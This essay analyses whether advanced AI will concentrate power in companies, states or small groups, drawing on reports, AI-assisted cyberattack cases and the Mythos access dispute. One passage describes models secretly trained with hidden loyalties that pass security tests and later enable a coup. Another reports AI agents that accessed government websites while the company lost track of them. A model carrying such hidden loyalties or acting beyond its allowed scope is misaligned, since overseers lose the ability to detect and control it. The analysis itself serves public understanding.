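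The episode raises a problem for Cotra's first rule, that companies must sell every model they use internally. The rule would have required Anthropic and OpenAI to sell models that can find flaws in the internet's cryptography. They could block that ability in the version they sold, as they say they are doing with safeguards on both their commercial and internal models. But the companies could still switch it on for themselves, leaving the kind of gap between them and their customers that the rule is supposed to prevent.

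### Would the government see it coming?

The usual reply to Cotra is that a government would notice a company becoming too powerful and stop it. Forethought, a research organization that studies how societies might handle the arrival of superintelligence, published estimates in its newsletter in November 2026 that give this reply a lot of weight. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), written under a screen name, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the danger and has the means to act.

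The figures apply only if superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. If there is a 50 percent chance that both happen, the figures fall to about 12 and 4 percent, plus some probability of takeover in the remaining cases. To make the estimates, nonplus combined gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs were also gut feelings, and gave wide ranges for the results.

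The numbers also measure a much more extreme outcome than most of this dispute is about. A company that wrote its own regulations, supplied an army that couldn't replace it and outlasted several presidents would not count unless fewer than 25 people came to control the future through it. The 8 percent figure is therefore little evidence of how likely companies are to gain power over states in more ordinary ways. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the numbers, and it places Bremmer's fusion above a corporate takeover in likelihood. Linch, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay, similarly thought partial or full nationalization much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worried about the power nationalization would give the executive branch.

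*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), an earlier Forethought report, explains why "can see the danger" may be the weaker half of the reply. Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry them out, and workers to keep the economy going, so all of these people have some power to refuse. AI that could do their jobs could also be loyal to a single person. A president or general might insist on such loyalty openly, while a company's chief executive could secretly direct the company's AI workforce to build it into the next generation of models, which would then build it into their successors. Military robots with this hidden loyalty could pass every security test and still carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. The last danger is exclusive access, in which a few people in a company or government keep superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion,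 cyberattack or weapons development for themselves.

A government could watch a company's revenue, staff and data centers closely and still miss a secret loyalty in its models, because the product would look like any other. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies audit models for such loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties, and that governments buy AI for critical purposes from more than one independent supplier. Having other vendors made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Claude, and would also make it harder for any one company to control the armed forces. These measures would not stop a head of state who controlled all the suppliers, which is a reason to worry about projects like the one Aschenbrenner predicted.

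Governments must also be willing to scrutinize AI companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

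Six AI companies signed a safety agreement with Trump, who called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Bremmer and Suleyman had said something similar about governments three years earlier. They had recommended that companies sign agreements alongside states, as these six did, but had also said that voluntary pledges were no substitute for binding rules. In October, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, described the leading companies as creating a national structure to govern themselves.

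Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that the accord gives no public authority the right to receive reports or impose sanctions. The auditors report to the company's own board, so a government might not see that a company was becoming too powerful. Görgen also recounts that OpenAI had just confirmed that its agents accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission earlier in the year. If a company can lose track of its own agents, officials may not learn much from the reports to its board, even if they can read them. Trump chose self-policing, though, and he or a successor could choose something else, which leaves the companies in a weaker position than if no president could regulate them.

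### Taxes, workers and antitrust

Companies might also gain influence without any crisis that would prompt a government to act. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. Rulers who live off oil revenue do not depend on taxing their people's work, so they have less reason to educate them or listen to them. If AI replaces most labor, states could live off taxes on AI companies and need their citizens less. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument to culture and politics. They think institutions have served people fairly well only because economies, states and cultures needed people to take part. As AI takes over that work, companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which will help them replace more people. Citizens would keep their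 votes but lose much of the economic power behind them. It is less clear whether states or companies would gain more power. A government that relies on a few taxpayers has to keep them happy, but it can also tax them heavily if their data centers are too expensive to move. Nor does resource wealth always weaken democracy, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

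Other critics deny that AI has to concentrate power. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson attribute the dominance of a few technology companies to policy choices that governments could reverse with antitrust law and other regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the same argument in *Artificial Power* (2025). But antitrust law has worked slowly. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge did not order remedies until September 2025, when he declined to break the company up.

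## The case that small groups will gain dangerous capability

Antitrust suits and chip controls work on large organizations that regulators can find. They do much less to stop a trained model from spreading, because it is very expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy. Even if nobody publishes or steals the model, another developer can usually train a similar one more cheaply months later, because chips and training methods keep improving.

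Running a given level of AI also gets cheaper. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match frontier performance within a year. The best open-weight models are too large for a home computer, but anyone can rent a server to run them. A small group with a rented server would still be far weaker than a company that can run a million copies of a better model. RAND's Wild Frontier scenario reflects the worry that a few copies might be enough to do enormous damage.

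### How far behind open models are

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well in cyberattack tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months. For AI capability in general, it found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026.

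These figures may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not.

The gap gives defenders some time, but it protects them only if they use that time to prepare. The size of the gap matters less to someone who wants to build a weapon than to a company competing with a rival, because the weapon builder only needs a model that is good enough. An open model that meets that standard will still meet it after the frontier advances, and its developer can't withdraw it, monitor its use or ban users. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models, and CAISI, the U.S. government's AI testing center, found that the safeguards of the Chinese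 model GLM-5.2 allow it to help develop cyberattacks.

### Two arguments that lead back to the state

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good for humanity or a mixed blessing, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His best-known example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. If only one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, a country of 300 million would have 300 people who did.

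Bostrom thinks three features, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", make the world vulnerable. Police can't reliably stop people from secretly preparing mass murder, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will always want to cause destruction. His hypothesis is that once technology reaches a certain level, devastation becomes almost certain unless the world exits this condition. Changing everyone's motives seems hopeless, so the remaining options are far stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom describes an extreme version of such policing, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something dangerous.

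Bostrom acknowledges that such a system would be an ideal tool for a tyrant. He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and warns about the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. Nobody can see a black ball before drawing it, so a government that wanted more surveillance could cite the danger at any time, and its critics could never prove it wrong.

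Mustafa Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, makes a less extreme argument. Suleyman expects AI and synthetic biology to make power easier for everyone to obtain, which would break up some states and make others more authoritarian. Governments already short of money and public trust might lose control of territory and services to groups that can provide their own. He points to Hezbollah, which has run schools, hospitals and an army inside Lebanon. Governments with more resources might use the same technology to watch and control their people more closely than any earlier state could. A catastrophe caused by a small group would push them further toward surveillance and control, because frightened citizens would ask for protection. Suleyman wants states to find a path between catastrophe and that kind of dystopia, but admits that it is narrow.

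In both arguments, small groups gain power first, but states may end up gaining more. For example, after 19 hijackers killed almost 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, the U.S. government created the Department of Homeland Security and greatly expanded surveillance, and much of that apparatus still exists. If AGI gave small groups dangerous capability, they might benefit only briefly.

Suleyman's argument leaves open which states would break and which would harden. Jackson (2026) partly answers this in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that countries good at absorbing AI accidents and attacks could overtake those that developed advanced AI first. If so, damage from small groups would also shift power between states, away from those with fragile infrastructure and slow governments.

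### Does AI help nonexperts?

The largest public trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory found little benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the work of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

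People with AI tended to get further before they failed. A later analysis by the same researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but a very large one looks unlikely for those models.

AI helped much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The difference between the two results fits Mitre's concession that knowing how to build a weapon is not the same as building it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas in 1995, had money and trained scientists but still failed to make an effective biological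 weapon. However, the laboratory trial used models that are well over a year old, and it tested only advice, not agents that could do part of the work themselves.

The evidence that AI helps attackers is much clearer for cyberattacks, which happen entirely on computers. Amazon's security team investigated a campaign that ran from January 11 to February 18, 2026. According to CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*, a Russian-speaking person or small group with limited technical skill used AI to compromise more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries. Amazon found no link to any state-sponsored group. AI made the attacker faster and more productive but did not make them an expert. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the attacker stole password databases and may have been preparing to demand ransoms, but moved on whenever a target was well defended.

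Attackers in the best-documented cases have often used commercial products. In June, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a beginner who breached 14 companies with Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. Keeping a model closed therefore doesn't make it safe by itself, but it does let the developer close an attacker's account. Developers will lose that option if this kind of attacker moves to open models.

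States use the same tools. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed the Chinese government sponsored had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, breaking into a few of them, with AI doing most of the work. This attack is evidence that AI strengthens at least some states. A state-backed group has salaries, intelligence about its targets and protection from arrest, and it may have been capable of the attack without AI. The Amazon case is better evidence that power is spreading, because the attacker apparently had none of these advantages. Many cases are harder to classify. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese-speaking hacker had broken into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, but the hacker's language does not show whether they worked for the Chinese government.

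### Who got Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, so it gave the model to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, to let them fix their flaws before attackers had anything similar.

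Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, and estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

Starting with the software that most people depend on is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible. It also meant that a private company decided whom to protect first, including in countries whose governments had no part in the decision. A bank that competes with JPMorganChase could reasonably resent having to wait. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI similarly gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers, governments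 and corporate partners. If defenders need AI to protect themselves from AI, as Cotra argues, then whoever decides who gets access has some of the power that people usually grant to a state.

On June 12 the U.S. government took back part of that power. Three days earlier, Anthropic had publicly released Fable 5, a version of the model with safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone. It did so the same day, although it thought the government was reacting to a minor way around Fable 5's safeguards.

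The order somewhat arbitrarily changed who had protection. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that the American security companies Dragos and Cisco kept the earlier preview while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organizations. Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*, noted that the government had not publicly explained how it was choosing them. Anthropic could decide who got the model until Washington objected, though it made little difference to the Europeans which of the two decided.

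### Can defenders keep up?

Defenders benefit from finding flaws first only if somebody fixes them. Anthropic said the new bottleneck was checking, reporting and patching the flaws. A patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

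Patching faster has risks too. In November 2026 a Microsoft outage, a halt to flights across the United States, disruptions at major banks and the failure of a classified NSA network all came within six days. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) cites a report, based on anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA blamed attempts to fix flaws that AI had found. If so, the fear of attacks by small groups caused this damage without any attack taking place.

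Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) gives a reason to think software defenders could eventually gain the advantage. When both sides have a little capability, each new flaw helps the attacker, who needs only one that the defender has missed. Once both have a lot, the defender may find nearly all the flaws first and can then send the same fix to every user. The Amazon attacker's habit of giving up on well-defended targets is consistent with this. But defenders must first get through the period in between, which is especially difficult for a hospital with old computers and no security staff. Fixing the flaws in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December also requires much of the internet to change its systems, which is slower than patching one program.

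Defense is slower in biology than in cybersecurity, because defenders can't update people's immune systems the way they update software, and a new vaccine takes months to develop and make even when everything goes well. Equal access to AI might therefore help both sides in cybersecurity while mostly helping attackers in biology. A single rule for all open-weight models would not account for this difference.

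### The case for openness

Supporters of open-weight models think the greater danger is that too few people will control AI. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting powerful models to approved companies and governments would concentrate power in them and leave everyone else unable to resist its abuse. The events of June support part of this argument. A European hospital that relied on Fable 5 lost access overnight because of an American order, but nobody could have taken away an open model it had already downloaded.

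Open models can also help with defense. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replied that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right, because Hugging Face has plenty of engineers who know how to use an open model and most hospitals don't.

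Open-weight models are also a less reliable check on power than their supporters suggest. The leading ones in these comparisons come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them for commercial reasons or because the Chinese government told them to. People would keep the models they had, but those would fall further behind newer ones each month. The freedom that open models give people outside governments therefore depends partly on the Chinese government.

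In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes an alternative to both central control and unlimited spread. He calls it "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for defense and decentralization. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as better air filtration against disease, or software mathematically proven to lack certain flaws. Buterin points to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and, in his view, helped it stay free. If defense is easy everywhere, people have less need for a strong state to protect them, and Bostrom's argument for surveillance is much weaker.

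D/acc suits biology especially well because clean indoor air protects people from both natural and deliberate epidemics, and nobody has to identify the attacker beforehand. But private buyers will tend to spend too little on it. A school, for example, gains only part of the benefit of its air filters, since the rest goes to people its students would have infected. Governments usually fill such gaps with taxes and building codes. This would require considerable state capacity, but much less knowledge of what citizens were doing.

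Defensive technology may also arrive too late. In a January 2025 follow-up essay, Buterin considered a last resort for that case, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He suggested that large AI chips could require regular approval from several international bodies to keep running. This would be among the strongest controls anyone has proposed for AI, and governments would have to agree to and enforce it.
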